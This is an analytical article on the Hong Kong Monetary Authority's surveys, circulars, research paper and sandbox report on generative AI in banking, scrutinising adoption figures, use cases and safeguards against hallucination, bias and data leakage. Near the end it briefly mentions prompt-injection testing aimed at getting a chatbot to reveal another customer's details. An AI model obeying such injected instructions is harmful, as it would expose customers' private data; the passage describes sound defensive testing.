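# The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's research and surveys on generative AI in banking

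## The HKMA and its May 2024 survey of 28 retail banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) is Hong Kong's central banking institution and supervises its banks. Since 2024 it has published several documents on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, code, images, audio or video. They include a survey of retail banks, letters setting out what it expects of banks, a research paper, and findings from trials. A research institute closely tied to the HKMA has also published surveys of the wider financial industry. The first figures came from a May 2024 survey, in which 39% of 28 retail banks reported that they were adopting generative AI or planning to.

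### What the HKMA does

The HKMA was established on 1 April 1993. It lists four functions: keeping the Hong Kong dollar stable under its link to the US dollar, promoting the stability of the financial system, helping to maintain the city as a financial centre, and managing the Exchange Fund, the pool of official assets that backs the currency. Banking supervision is part of the second function. The Banking Ordinance gives the Monetary Authority, legally the HKMA's chief executive, the power to authorize and supervise firms that take deposits. These firms are called authorized institutions and fall into three classes. At the end of 2024 there were 150 licensed banks, 15 restricted licence banks and 11 deposit-taking companies, 176 institutions in all, according to the *Banking Stability* chapter of the HKMA's annual report.

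According to the HKMA's *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024), the collection of its standing guidelines, supervision aims to provide some protection for depositors and keep the banking system stable. The HKMA takes a risk-based approach, so its staff check whether a bank's risk management and internal controls are adequate. To do this for a new technology, they need information that a bank's accounts will not contain. An on-site examination covers one bank at a time, and in 2024 the HKMA carried out only two on consumer protection, along with 237 thematic reviews in that area. A questionnaire can reach every retail bank at once and show which ones have the technology and how they use it, before the HKMA decides what guidance to write. The HKMA followed this order in 2024, surveying banks in May and issuing guidance in August.

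### Circulars, research papers and surveys

The HKMA states what it expects of authorized institutions in circulars, which are letters to their chief executives. In the statutory guidelines of its manual, "should", "must" and "are expected to" mark a minimum standard, while "may" and "are encouraged to" mark best practice. Even a statutory guideline does not have the force of law by itself, but a bank that ignores one can put its authorization in doubt. The circulars on AI are not part of the manual, but they use the same vocabulary. In *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its circular of 19 August, the HKMA "expects" all banks to extend its earlier AI principles to generative AI in customer-facing applications.

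Research papers carry less weight. The main one is the HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Space* (2024), which two consultancies, Quinlan & Associates and KPMG China, helped to research and draft. Its advice to banks appears under the heading "suggested practices". The covering letter, the HKMA's *Research Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), is a circular, but in it the HKMA only encourages banks to review the paper and consider how they might test the technology. How binding a recommendation is therefore depends on its wording as well as the type of document it appears in. In its surveys, the HKMA only asks banks for answers.

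The larger surveys come from the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research (HKIMR), whose independence from the HKMA is limited. According to the HKMA's web page *Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research* (2020), the HKMA founded the institute in August 1999, and in June 2019 the institute became a subsidiary of the new Hong Kong Academy of Finance. The HKMA and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions set up the academy together. In a July 2025 job advertisement, *Manager (Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research)* (2025), the HKMA called the institute a subsidiary of both the academy and itself, and said it would second the successful candidates to the institute from its own staff. When HKIMR released its generative AI report in April 2025, the government issued the announcement, *Report on "Financial Services in the Era of Generative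 AI"*, on the HKMA's behalf.

The foreword to the HKMA's September 2024 paper also blurs authorship by listing AI reports from 2020 and 2021 among the HKMA's own publications, while the paper's bibliography credits them to the academy and HKIMR. This overlap doesn't make an HKIMR report a supervisory instruction, but it does mean that a bank filling in an HKIMR questionnaire may well think of its supervisor as one of the readers.

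In order of date, the main documents are:

- **1 and 5 November 2019:** two HKMA circulars on AI in banking, one on risk management and one on consumer protection, on which the later guidance builds.
- **19 August 2024:** the HKMA circular on generative AI and consumer protection, with the May 2024 survey attached as Annex 2.
- **20 September 2024:** the HKMA circular on the GenA.I. Sandbox, a programme run with the technology hub Cyberport in which banks test generative AI under controlled conditions and get supervisory feedback.
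- **27 September 2024:** the HKMA circular announcing its research paper on generative AI in financial services.
- **9 April 2025:** HKIMR's report on generative AI across Hong Kong's financial industry, which the academy announced in the Hong Kong Academy of Finance's *Report on "Financial Services in the Era of Generative AI"* (2025).
- **2026:** a further HKIMR survey.

### The basic terms

The HKMA's widest category is big data analytics and artificial intelligence (BDAI), which covers everything from models that score loan applicants to chatbots. It includes generative AI, which creates new content based on vast amounts of data. Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, are the kind of generative AI that matters most for a bank's paperwork.

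The best-known fault of these models is hallucination, in which a model presents false or invented content as fact. The HKMA's definition also covers output that looks realistic but is incomplete, lacks important information or has little to do with the context. Under that definition, a loan agreement summary that leaves out the early-repayment fee is a hallucination even if every sentence in it is true.

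Retrieval-augmented generation is one way to reduce the problem. The system looks up documents outside the model's training data, such as a bank's current product terms, and the model uses them to answer without being retrained. The HKMA says this makes responses more accurate and up to date, though a model can still misinterpret the documents. Another safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person retains control of the decision the AI helps to make and can stop a wrong or misleading output before it takes effect.

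### Who answered, and how many said yes

The HKMA's two-page *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* gives the results of its May 2024 survey of 28 authorized institutions that mainly serve retail customers. The HKMA attached the results to a circular signed by its executive director for banking conduct, whose field is how banks treat their customers. That probably explains why it chose retail-focused institutions.

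The 28 surveyed banks appear to be Hong Kong's entire retail banking sector. The *Banking Stability* chapter of the HKMA's annual report for 2025 refers to "all 28 retail banks", and the HKMA gives the same number for the retail banks in a 2024 anti-fraud scheme. If the two groups are the same, the survey covered every retail bank, so there is no need to ask whether the sample represents the retail sector. The survey provides no evidence about the rest of the industry. The 28 banks make up about 16% of Hong Kong's 176 authorized institutions, so "39% of Hong Kong's banks" would be a misreading.

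Of the 28 banks, 21 (75%) reported adopting or planning to adopt BDAI, and 11 (39%) reported the same of generative AI. Each bank accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so the generative AI rate would have been 36% with one fewer adopter and 43% with one more. One bank approving a pilot could have changed the rate by more than the results of many national surveys change in a year.

The HKMA treats generative AI as a kind of BDAI, so the 11 banks should all be among the 21. If so, ten banks had or planned only older forms of AI, and seven had no AI and no plans for any. The seven are perhaps the more surprising group, given that the HKMA had been publishing on AI in banking since 2019.

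The count gives every bank equal weight, but the HKMA's retail category includes both digital banks, which operate mainly online, and large banks such as the Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation. The 11 banks that answered yes could serve most of the city's retail customers or a small minority of them. The HKMA did not publish the banks' names or sizes, which would be needed to determine their share.

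The banks also knew that the HKMA was conducting the survey. The HKMA promotes financial technology under an initiative called "All banks go Fintech", so a bank with a half-formed plan had a reason to mention it. But the HKMA can also question a bank's controls, which was a reason to keep quiet. The results don't show which reason was stronger.

### What the banks used it for

The HKMA published the uses in two bar charts, one for BDAI and one for generative AI.

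| BDAI use | Count | Generative AI use | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational automation and document processing | 20 | Summarisation and translation | 10 |
| Money-laundering and fraud detection | 19 | Coding | 4 |
| Identity checks | 18 | Drafting customer responses | 2 |
| Sales and marketing | 13 | Sales and marketing materials | 2 |
| Customer chatbots | 12 | Internal chatbots | 2 |
| Credit assessment | 8 | | |
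| Controls and monitoring | 8 | | |
| Human resources | 6 | | |
| Internal chatbots | 2 | | |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | | |

It is not entirely clear whether the numbers count banks or use cases. The charts are titled "use cases by categories", so a bank with two separate fraud tools might be counted twice in one row. But no row exceeds the number of adopting banks, and the top rows are one short of it (20 against 21, and 10 against 11), which would fit a count of banks. If the numbers do count banks, nearly every bank interested in generative AI wanted it for summarising and translating, and fewer than half wanted it for any one of the other listed uses.

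The totals differ a good deal on either reading. The BDAI chart has 107 entries, about five for each of the 21 banks, while the generative AI chart has 20, fewer than two for each of the 11. A typical adopting bank used older AI in many departments, whereas generative AI had one main use and a few minor ones.

Banks reported different kinds of uses for BDAI and generative AI. The leading BDAI uses were in internal operations, such as processing forms, flagging suspicious payments and verifying customers' identities. Banks also reported using BDAI for customer chatbots (12) and credit assessment (8), neither of which appears in the generative AI chart. Sixteen of that chart's 20 entries are for the bank's own staff. The HKMA classed the other four, drafting replies and preparing marketing materials, as customer-facing activities, but in both cases the system produces material for the bank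 to send. Going by the labels, no bank reported a generative AI system that customers used directly.

The survey differs slightly from the circular that introduced it. In the circular, the HKMA gives internal chatbots and coding as its examples of current generative AI use. Together they account for six entries in the survey, while summarisation and translation, which the circular does not mention, account for ten.

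The authority also drew conclusions that the survey results do not support. It wrote that its 2019 principles had helped BDAI to develop healthily, "as seen in the proliferation of use cases" in the survey, and had raised customers' confidence. The published results are a count from one month, and without an earlier count they cannot show growth or its cause. The respondents were banks rather than customers, so the survey did not measure customers' confidence directly.

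### "Adopting or planning to adopt"

The main problem with the 39% figure is that it combines banks already using generative AI with banks that only planned to. The HKMA did not publish separate figures for the two groups, a time limit for the plans, or any measure of how many employees used the tools. At least some of the 11 banks were already using generative AI, because the HKMA describes where the "adopted" applications had come from, but the number doing so in May 2024 could be almost anything up to 11.

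Figures on AI for detecting money laundering suggest how wide the gap between current and planned use can be. In September 2024 the HKMA told banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study whether AI could help them monitor transactions for money laundering, and to submit plans by the end of March 2025. The HKMA reported that the plans indicated more than 30% of the banks had already deployed AI tools for this purpose and that the share would exceed 80% within two years. The May 2024 survey question, which combined current and planned use, would have produced a single figure of over 80% for these banks. The ratio cannot simply be applied to generative AI, because the group of banks and the technology are different, but it is a good reason not to read the survey's 39% as a rate of use.

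Gibson Dunn's client briefing *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Issues Guidance on Gen-AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024), published a month after the results came out, correctly explained that the 39% had either adopted generative AI or planned to. The firm took the number as a sign of "significant interest", which is about what it measures. HKIMR's April 2025 figure of 75% for generative AI should be read with the same care. It happens to match the 2024 figure for BDAI, but it covers other kinds of financial firm and includes those still exploring where to invest.

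### Products from outside suppliers

Most of the generative AI applications that banks had adopted were off-the-shelf products from outside suppliers, though the HKMA gave no figure. This is consistent with the listed uses, since general-purpose assistants can summarise, translate and write code with little or no customisation for a bank.

A bank can adopt generative AI by buying licences, without hiring a machine-learning team or training a model, so the adoption rate could climb quickly after May 2024 without banks having learned much about how the systems work. The supplier typically chooses the training data and decides when to change the model, and a bank may have little means of inspecting either. But under the August circular, the bank's board remains accountable for what the system does in customer-facing work.

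Third-party concentration is the risk that one fault or outage will affect many banks at once because they buy from the same few suppliers. The HKMA noted that banks used a wide range of outside providers for BDAI, but it made no such comment about generative AI and named no suppliers. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the 11 banks relied on many companies or only a few.

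## The September 2024 research paper and its 59 use cases

The HKMA's May 2024 survey found that 39% of retail banks were adopting generative AI or planning to, but it described each use in only a few words (HKMA, 2024). *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Space*, which the HKMA published on 27 September 2024, counts 59 uses that 16 organisations had adopted or were planning, and explains how some of them work. It gives no new adoption rate, although its executive summary reads as if a survey of 137 people had produced one.

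### A 2023 survey and a set of interviews

In that summary, the HKMA says it surveyed 137 practitioners across the industry and interviewed 16 organisations "to gauge the current adoption efforts" of generative AI. The chapter on adoption does not report how many of the 137 worked at firms that used generative AI. The only two charts that use their answers show how much impact they expected from AI and what they saw as obstacles to it. The HKMA dates both charts to 2023 and credits them to its Fintech Adoption Study. It credits the charts of use cases to the interviews.

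So the 137 almost certainly answered their questions in 2023, for a different study that the HKMA commissioned from KPMG and Quinlan & Associates, the two firms that later worked on the generative AI paper. The HKMA published that study as part of a plan to promote financial technology. According to its *New Roadmap to Promote Fintech Adoption in Financial Services Sector* (2023), the HKMA released the plan jointly with the securities and insurance regulators on 25 August 2023. That was 13 months before the generative AI paper.

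The full results are in the HKMA's *A Bridge to the Future* (2023). The consultants surveyed 219 senior executives, 183 at financial firms and 36 at technology providers, and held 15 interviews with 46 executives. They asked about five kinds of financial technology, including AI. The HKMA's definition of AI covered generative AI as well as software that reads scanned documents, automates routine clicks or recognises a face. The text of the 2023 report contains neither the number 137 nor the percentages in the later charts. Perhaps 137 of the 219 answered the questions on AI, but the HKMA does not explain the difference.

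The covering letter to banks fits this reading, because in it the HKMA says the paper's applications and challenges came from interviews and doesn't mention a survey.

Of the 137 people in the industry who answered, 82% expected AI to have a moderate or high impact on serving customers, and 79% expected the same for running operations and risk management. These expectations were about AI in general and date from when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so they don't show how many firms were using generative AI in 2024.

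In the 2023 study, executives told the consultants that they were unsure how much proprietary information to feed into generative AI models and whether their data would stay inside the company's firewall. Many wanted clearer rules on ethical use. They were also wary of outside suppliers. Across the investment, insurance and environmental products studied, the HKMA found that 30% of financial firms preferred to build their own tools and only 12% preferred to rely on third parties, with most of the rest wanting a mix. Yet by May 2024 most of the generative AI applications that retail banks had adopted were off-the-shelf products. The two findings cover different firms and technologies, but they suggest that banks bought ready-made generative AI because few could build their own.

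### Who the 16 organisations were

The HKMA does not publish a list of interviewees, but the paper's acknowledgements thank 16 organisations for their input. These match the interviews closely enough that they are very probably the interviewees.

Eight of the 16 organisations are banks: Bank of China (Hong Kong), Bank of Communications (Hong Kong), Citibank (Hong Kong), Hang Seng Bank, the Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation (HSBC), JPMorgan Chase Bank, PAO Bank and Standard Chartered Bank (Hong Kong). Three are insurers (HSBC Life, OneDegree and Zurich), and the HKMA mentions elsewhere that it interviewed three insurance companies. The others are the fund manager FIL Investment Management, J.P. Morgan Securities, the credit rating agency Moody's, and two technology suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

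The 16 organisations belong to 13 corporate groups, because HSBC, Hang Seng Bank and HSBC Life are in one group and the two JPMorgan companies are in another. Companies in a group often share software, so two of the 59 use cases could describe the same system.

The HKMA repeatedly refers to "16 financial institutions", but that total includes two technology suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Both sell generative AI, and at least one of the uses in the paper is a supplier's report about a client.

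The HKMA also doesn't explain how it chose the 16 firms for the interviews, which KPMG and Quinlan & Associates coordinated. A firm with no generative AI would have had little to contribute, so the 16 were probably picked because they had some. "8 out of 16" therefore doesn't mean half of Hong Kong's financial firms, and comparing it with the 39% wouldn't show growth.

### Counting the internal uses

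The HKMA calls a use internal-facing if it helps employees do their work, and external-facing if it serves customers directly without an employee stepping in. It sorts the 59 cases into a four-cell chart by whether each use is internal-facing or external-facing and whether it is current or planned. The cells contain 47, 6, 4 and 2 cases.

In the text, the HKMA gives only the largest number, 47 reported cases aimed at supporting employees. Fintech News Hong Kong's *HK Financial Institutions Embrace GenAI to Boost Efficiency and Streamline Internal Operations* (2024) converted 47 of 59 into a percentage and reported that 80% of uses were internal. It also said the study had "polled 137 industry practitioners", which makes the 80% appear to come from a sizeable survey. In a later article, on HKIMR's April 2025 report, Fintech News Hong Kong repeated the 80% and attributed it to a 2023 study.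 The year 2023 is correct for the figure of 137 but not for the interviews.

The 80% figure understates the share of internal uses because it counts only the 47 cases in one cell, apparently the one for current internal uses. The cell for planned internal uses appears to hold another six, which brings the total to 53 of 59, or about 90%. The remaining six cases, two in one cell and four in the other, are external. Among uses already in place, the internal share was higher, at more than 92%.

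The internal share is so high partly because of how the September paper defines internal use. Suppose a bank uses generative AI to draft a reply to a customer, and an employee checks the draft and sends it. The HKMA classed this as a customer-facing activity in the results of its May survey. Under the September paper's definition it is internal, because an employee stands between the system and the customer. By that definition, all 20 of the generative AI uses in the May survey would be internal, instead of 16. The internal share is therefore a poor measure of how much AI-written text reaches customers, since they can receive a good deal of it from "internal" tools.

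The HKMA also separates eight general uses, such as writing up minutes and generating code, from 51 specific to finance. It publishes no definition of a use case or of "current", so a trial with a few staff may count the same as a tool a whole bank relies on.

### What the banks reported

The HKMA shows how many organisations were active in each of nine areas of finance-specific use. The figures for banks look rather different from the totals.

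| Area | All 16 organisations | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching new customers online | 2 | 1 |
| Creating marketing content | 2 | 0 |
| Research and analysis | 10 | 5 |
| Tailoring sales approaches | 3 | 3 |
| Customer servicing | 7 | 1 |
| Reports to customers | 1 | 1 |
| Customer risk checks | 4 | 3 |
| Monitoring regulation | 2 | 2 |
| Technology risk | 3 | 1 |

These are counts of organisations, so a bank with three research tools appears once in the research row. Research and analysis was the only area in which more than half of the eight banks were active. Customer servicing ranks second overall, but only one of its seven organisations was a bank. The others were the group's three insurers, its two technology suppliers and a securities firm.

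Banks were more prominent in work that regulation requires. Four organisations used generative AI to summarise documents when checking a new customer's finances and risk of money laundering, and three of them were banks. Both organisations that used it to keep up with regulation were banks. One uses it to compare its policies with new rules and find gaps, which matters because there is a great deal to read and the bank is liable for any rule it misses.

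The HKMA's counts are not entirely consistent. For example, it lists one organisation under complaint analysis but describes two in the text. The numbers are so small that a difference of one organisation can change the order of the rows, so the table is more useful as a guide to what banks were trying than as a ranking.

### Summarising product documents

The most common single use was internal research, the HKMA's term for help with finding and understanding a firm's own documents. Eight of the 16 organisations had some form of it.

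One major Hong Kong bank uses generative AI to write short summaries of its product documents and guidelines, with references to the originals. An employee preparing for a sales meeting reads the summary instead of the full documents and checks the references if necessary. A second major bank has a similar tool and wants to extend it to all its internal information, so that staff could ask a question and get the relevant passage. Another bank's system answers new employees' questions from policy documents in English and simplified Chinese, which is useful for a bank with offices in both Hong Kong and mainland China.

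The references are the most important safeguard in the first tool. If the summary gives an early-repayment fee as 1%, the employee can check that figure against the source. References help much less with omissions. If the summary leaves out the fee, there is no reference to follow, and the employee will notice only by reading the original or already knowing the product. The people most likely to use the tool, such as new staff, are also the least likely to notice that something is missing.

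Although the tool is internal, an error can reach a customer if the employee repeats it in good faith in the meeting. The customer has no reason to suspect that AI was involved. The HKMA does not report how often the summaries were wrong or how often employees opened the sources.

### Drafting replies to customers

Seven of the 16 organisations used generative AI to manage enquiries. When a customer sends a question or complaint, the system drafts an answer using information about that customer, and an employee reviews and finalises the draft before sending it. Some firms also use the technology to monitor calls and flag poor service.

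Firms gave the HKMA two main reasons, speed and consistency. They receive more enquiries than staff can answer promptly. One interviewee had struggled to get employees to write in a uniform, professional tone, and began giving them a draft to start from. A global bank made the same point about its answers to complaints.

Consistency has a drawback that the HKMA doesn't discuss. If twenty employees all start from the same system's drafts, a mistake in the system can appear in every reply on the subject, whereas an employee who misunderstands a fee and writes his or her own replies misleads only the customers he or she deals with. Reviewers can catch the system's mistake, but one who has approved a hundred good drafts in a row may not read the next one closely.

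### The efficiency figures

The paper's most quotable numbers are the gains that firms attributed to these tools. The chapter on adoption has five:

- A global securities firm cut the time needed to draft replies by 33%.
- A global insurer more than tripled the number of enquiries it handled each day.
- An insurer cut the work that follows a customer call by 30%, according to its technology supplier.
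- A global securities firm halved the time it spent analysing complaint calls.
- A global credit rating agency cut the time for credit analysis tasks by 27%.

None of the five comes from a bank. The banks in the paper mention greater efficiency and better decisions but give no numbers, so the paper contains no measured gain for the institutions the HKMA supervises.

All five are the firms' own reports, and the third is second-hand. The HKMA gives no method for any of them. It doesn't say how many replies or calls the firms measured, over what period, or what they compared the results with, and it doesn't describe a control group of similar employees doing the same work without the tool. Without a control group, a firm that introduces generative AI along with new software and extra training can easily credit the whole improvement to the AI.

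The first two figures are also hard to reconcile, although the HKMA presents the tools as similar. A 33% cut in drafting time would let an employee who only drafted finish about 1.5 times as many replies in a day (1 ÷ 0.67), but tripling the number requires cutting the time per case by two-thirds. The insurer may have started with a slower process, changed other things at the same time, or counted cases differently.

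Even the 33% covers only one step. If a reply used to take 12 minutes to draft and 3 to check, a 33% cut would bring drafting down to 8 minutes and the total from 15 to 11, a saving of 27%. If the employee then needed 5 minutes to check the AI's draft, the saving would fall to 13%. These times are invented, but they show why a firm would need to time the whole job. It would also need to count errors, and none of the five figures comes with an error rate.

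Tools like these probably save some time, since language models are good at summarising and drafting, but the paper can't establish how much.

### Chatbots for customers, still at the planning stage

The interviewed firms were interested in letting customers use generative AI directly, most obviously through a chatbot. Many already had internal tools that answered employees' questions from a store of documents, and they could easily offer something similar to the public. An insurance customer could then file a claim at midnight, or ask whether a policy covered a particular loss, without calling anyone.

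Firms also described plans that went further, including tools that would suggest changes to a customer's investments when relevant news appeared, and avatars that would judge from a customer's face or voice whether they were confused. One bank wanted to use automated calls to remind borrowers of repayments and find out why they were late.

The HKMA reports that interviewees saw such plans as long-term aspirations. Most financial institutions doubted that the technology could give customers reliable and accurate answers every time, and one supplier said its clients wanted more explainable output. The law was also a worry, because a system that recommends an investment may be giving investment advice, which is a regulated activity in Hong Kong, and it was unclear who would be liable for a bad recommendation.

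In its commentary, the HKMA puts more weight on the second reason, writing that many of the customer-facing tools were technically feasible and that firms had held back because regulation was immature. But a chatbot can be feasible to build and still make too many mistakes for customer use, and clearer rules would not fix that. The firms also had some motive to stress regulation, because they were speaking to a regulator that could change it.

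When the firms commented on unclear rules, they may have been asking for guidance that the HKMA issued before the paper came out. The HKMA published its August circular on customer-facing uses less than six weeks before the paper. The paper doesn't give the dates of the interviews.

### Three hurdles to adoption

The HKMA ends its discussion of adoption with three hurdles. Of the 137 respondents in 2023, 66% (about 90 people) rated compliance and risk concerns as a moderate or major challenge, 58% (about 79) said the same of extensive resource requirements, and 49% (about 67) of a lack of practical knowledge. The HKMA presents these as obstacles to generative AI, but the study was about AI as a whole, and the answers predate most of the uses in the paper.

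The 2024 interviews provide better evidence on generative AI, but no percentages. Firms' main compliance fear was that confidential information would leak. One technology provider complained that simple tools could face the same scrutiny as advanced ones, and proposed that regulators classify uses by risk. To improve their knowledge, one bank wanted training from regulators and another wanted to hear how its competitors had dealt with the rules.

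Testing is part of the resource problem. A firm has to pay for data preparation, validation and adjustment before it knows whether a tool will earn the money back, and one bank told the HKMA that validating an AI model and documenting the results could take several months for a single use. A large bank can spread that cost over thousands of employees, but a small one may find that the checks cost more than the tool saves, so the experience of HSBC or Citibank may not apply to the rest of the sector.

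## Risks named and practices recommended to banks

The HKMA's August 2024 circular set out its expectations for banks that use generative AI with customers. Its September paper included a chapter of suggested practices for generative AI projects in general. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, published on 31 October 2025, described what happened when ten banks tried such measures in the GenA.I. Sandbox. These documents cover hallucination, bias and data leakage at length, but cover dependence on outside suppliers in much less detail.

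### The August 2024 circular

In the circular, the HKMA extends its 2019 consumer protection principles to generative AI under four headings:

- Governance and accountability: the board and senior management remain accountable for every decision that generative AI drives. They should define what a customer-facing system is for, set policies and controls, and make sure the bank validates the model.
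- Fairness: the models should produce objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes, without unfair bias against any customer or group.
- Transparency and disclosure: banks should tell customers that they are using generative AI, why, and what its limitations are.
- Data privacy and protection: banks should safeguard customer data, comply with Hong Kong's privacy ordinance and pay due regard to the privacy commissioner's guidance on AI.

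In "the early stage" of deploying a customer-facing system, the HKMA also expects a bank to keep a human in the loop and to let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in a decision. The opt-out applies only "as far as practicable". A bank that can't offer one should give customers a way to request a review, and the HKMA will accept other measures that have the same effect.

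The HKMA doesn't define the early stage by a number of months or customers or by an error rate, so each bank has to judge when it ends. Keeping a human in the loop of a live chatbot also seems difficult, because customers would have to wait for an employee to approve each answer, but without that approval they may read a mistake before the bank notices it. A bank could limit the chatbot to general product questions and have staff handle anything that requires a decision, although customers would still read some answers that no employee had checked.

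Banks have good reason to treat the circular as more than advice, although it isn't law and *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks* (Shen) described guidelines of this kind as non-binding. Gibson Dunn recommended that banks update their policies to ensure compliance with the circular, and in April 2025 an HKMA deputy chief executive repeated that banks "are expected" to keep a human in the loop (Chan, 2025, *Opening remarks*).

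The September paper has a lower standing than the HKMA's supervisory expectations, even though the word "should" appears on nearly every page of its suggested practices. A bank that launches a chatbot with neither an opt-out nor a review channel falls short of a supervisory expectation, but the paper's security exercises are only suggestions unless another rule requires them.

The paper and the speech also do not limit the early-stage safeguards to customer-facing systems, so the safeguards seem to cover internal tools too. The circular, which is the better guide to what the HKMA expects, mentions them only for customer-facing systems.

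### Hallucination

A language model builds an answer from words that are likely to follow one another, so its answer can be plausible but false. Firms told the HKMA about several defences against this. They limited the system to answering from a knowledge base of approved documents, required it to give sources and indicate how closely an answer matched the original text, and had employees review output before anyone used it.

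Banks in the sandbox wrote such limits into their models' instructions. One example from the HKMA instructs a chatbot to use only the supplied product information and otherwise refer the customer to a hotline. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, and the HKMA calls this method a mitigation rather than a guarantee. The banks found they also needed retrieval-augmented generation or further model training.

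The September paper also suggests a check from the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes software security guidance. The bank asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. If they differ, at least one is probably wrong.

Asking a chatbot the same question several times catches errors that vary between attempts, but the answers can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose a bank raises its early-withdrawal penalty from 30 to 60 days' interest but leaves the old terms in the knowledge base. The chatbot may find the old terms every time and give five identical wrong answers. The same can happen without an outdated document. If the model has a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong figure each time, five independent attempts will all produce it 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

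A low "temperature", another common setting, makes agreement between repeated answers even less informative. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. One sandbox bank set it at around 0.1 to 0.3 to reduce invented answers to product enquiries. At zero, the model picks the most probable word at each step, so repeated answers will nearly always match, whether they are right or wrong. A bank that uses a low temperature and checks whether repeated answers match also needs to compare them with the correct answers.

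Another bank found that product and service names in its training data were causing unexpected errors. It trained the model to write placeholders instead, which its software then replaced with the current name or value from a live database. This seems more reliable for fees and rates because the model no longer has to reproduce them from its training data, though it could still output the wrong placeholder.

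### Bias

A model can pick up stereotypes from its training data and treat customers differently because of their age, sex or race. In the circular, the HKMA suggests anonymising some kinds of data, training on data that fairly represent the population, and correcting for bias when people validate and review the model. Anonymising has limits in conversation, since a customer can reveal her approximate age by mentioning her grandchildren.

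The opt-out and the right to a human review help customers who suspect a problem. But an older customer who gets a less helpful answer because of her age can't see what the chatbot would have told a younger person, so the bank has to look for the difference.

One sandbox bank tested its chatbot for bias using pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute, such as gender or nationality. It replaced any demographic words in the answers with placeholders, then measured how similar the two answers were. It also used language models to assess the answers' clarity and tone. The bank assessed more than 500 results, but the HKMA doesn't report how often the bank found bias.

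The method is sensible, but it tests only for equal treatment, so two equally bad answers would pass. Some differences are justified, for example when a product has an age limit, so a person still has to judge the pairs of answers that differ.

The HKMA's example of a remedy, a filter that rewrites customers' questions before they reach the model, is less convincing. A question about whether a product suits "an elderly retiree" becomes one about a person with low risk tolerance and a fixed income. The HKMA says this prevents assumptions based on age, but the rewriting itself relies on such an assumption. A retiree with large savings and an appetite for risk would get advice based on the wrong profile.

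### Data leakage

Confidential information can leak when an employee types it into an outside supplier's system, when a model reproduces part of its training data, or when the search component retrieves a file the user isn't authorized to see. In the September paper, the HKMA recommends encrypting data in storage and in transit and strictly controlling access. It also mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

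Most of the financial institutions interviewed went further and ran their systems on their own premises with no internet connection. The HKMA explains that many uses were still in testing and needed close control. This is compatible with the May 2024 finding that most applications banks had adopted were off-the-shelf, since a bank can install a bought product on its own machines. On-premises systems cost more and are harder to expand, so the firms may not keep this arrangement as use grows. Access controls still matter because on-premises systems don't prevent leaks between departments.

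Banks in the sandbox also tried to limit the data that the models could leak. They collected only the fields a task required, masked names and identity card numbers, and replaced some real records with artificial ones. They also limited who could use each store of documents and how long the data stayed there. The HKMA does not report the number of leaks or masking failures, so readers can't compare how well the methods worked.

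### Dependence on suppliers

The HKMA discusses the risks of relying on outside suppliers in its September paper and sandbox report, but not in its August circular. In the September paper, it notes that most institutions using generative AI had chosen established technology providers. It warns that an outside supplier may limit customisation and create "vendor dependency", and asks institutions to carry out due diligence by checking that the supplier's practices meet their own standards. In the sandbox report, the HKMA adds that a bank using a closed model, whose inner workings the supplier keeps private, knows less about how the supplier changes it.

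The circular, the suggested practices and the sandbox report cover the relationship between one bank and its supplier, but contain no analysis of many banks relying on the same supplier. Due diligence doesn't solve that problem, because ten banks could each correctly find the same supplier sound and still lose their chatbots in the same outage. Identifying the risk requires knowing which suppliers all the banks use, and the HKMA is much better placed to find that out than any single bank.

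The sandbox could have provided a small example of several banks relying on the same supplier. Its first round involved ten banks and four technology partners, so if each bank had used one of the four, at least one partner would have served three or more banks. But the HKMA's list of participants does not show, in most cases, which banks worked with which partners.

The HKMA's *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond* includes a plan for guidance on applying new third-party risk principles from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. The plan covers service providers in general, but the guidance may also help banks manage risks from AI suppliers.

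### Taking a chatbot through the suggested steps

The HKMA groups its suggested practices into three phases. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about fixed deposits would begin the pre-deployment phase with a business case. The bank would state the problem in numbers, perhaps the cost of answering these questions by telephone, and choose measures of success.

The bank then builds a small prototype. It decides whether to use a ready-made model or customise one, and whether to build the system itself or buy it. Many interviewed firms connected a ready-made model to their own documents. The screen should label generated content and warn that it may be inaccurate. The bank also plans for system failures and budgets for staff to serve customers who opt out. The cost of these staff could remove much of the expected saving, so the business case should include it from the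 start.

In the deployment phase, the bank connects the chatbot to its other systems, decides where to store the data, and then tests the chatbot for weaknesses. Testers might try to make it reveal another customer's details through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text that a model reads. The HKMA also recommends simulating heavy traffic and outages, and testing backup plans. For this chatbot, the backup could simply be to send customers to the telephone line.

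After launch, the bank regularly reviews answers, lets users rate them and reports serious errors to the people who can correct them. Most of the interviewed institutions logged who used a system, what they asked and what it replied. These logs help a bank trace a wrong answer, but they also create a new store of sensitive information, because customers will include account details in their questions. The HKMA tells institutions to consider how sensitive the logs are but doesn't suggest how long to keep them.

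The phases are a reasonable checklist, and much of it would suit any large software project. The HKMA sets no minimum performance standard, so a bank can follow every step and still not know whether an error rate of 1% is low enough to launch.

### What banks tried in the sandbox

The trials ran in 2025 on shared computers at Cyberport. The HKMA chose 15 use cases from more than 40 proposals, partly for their novelty and technical complexity, so the results come from ambitious projects rather than typical ones. Chu's (2025) covering letter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* encourages banks to review the report, so the report has about the same standing as the suggested practices.

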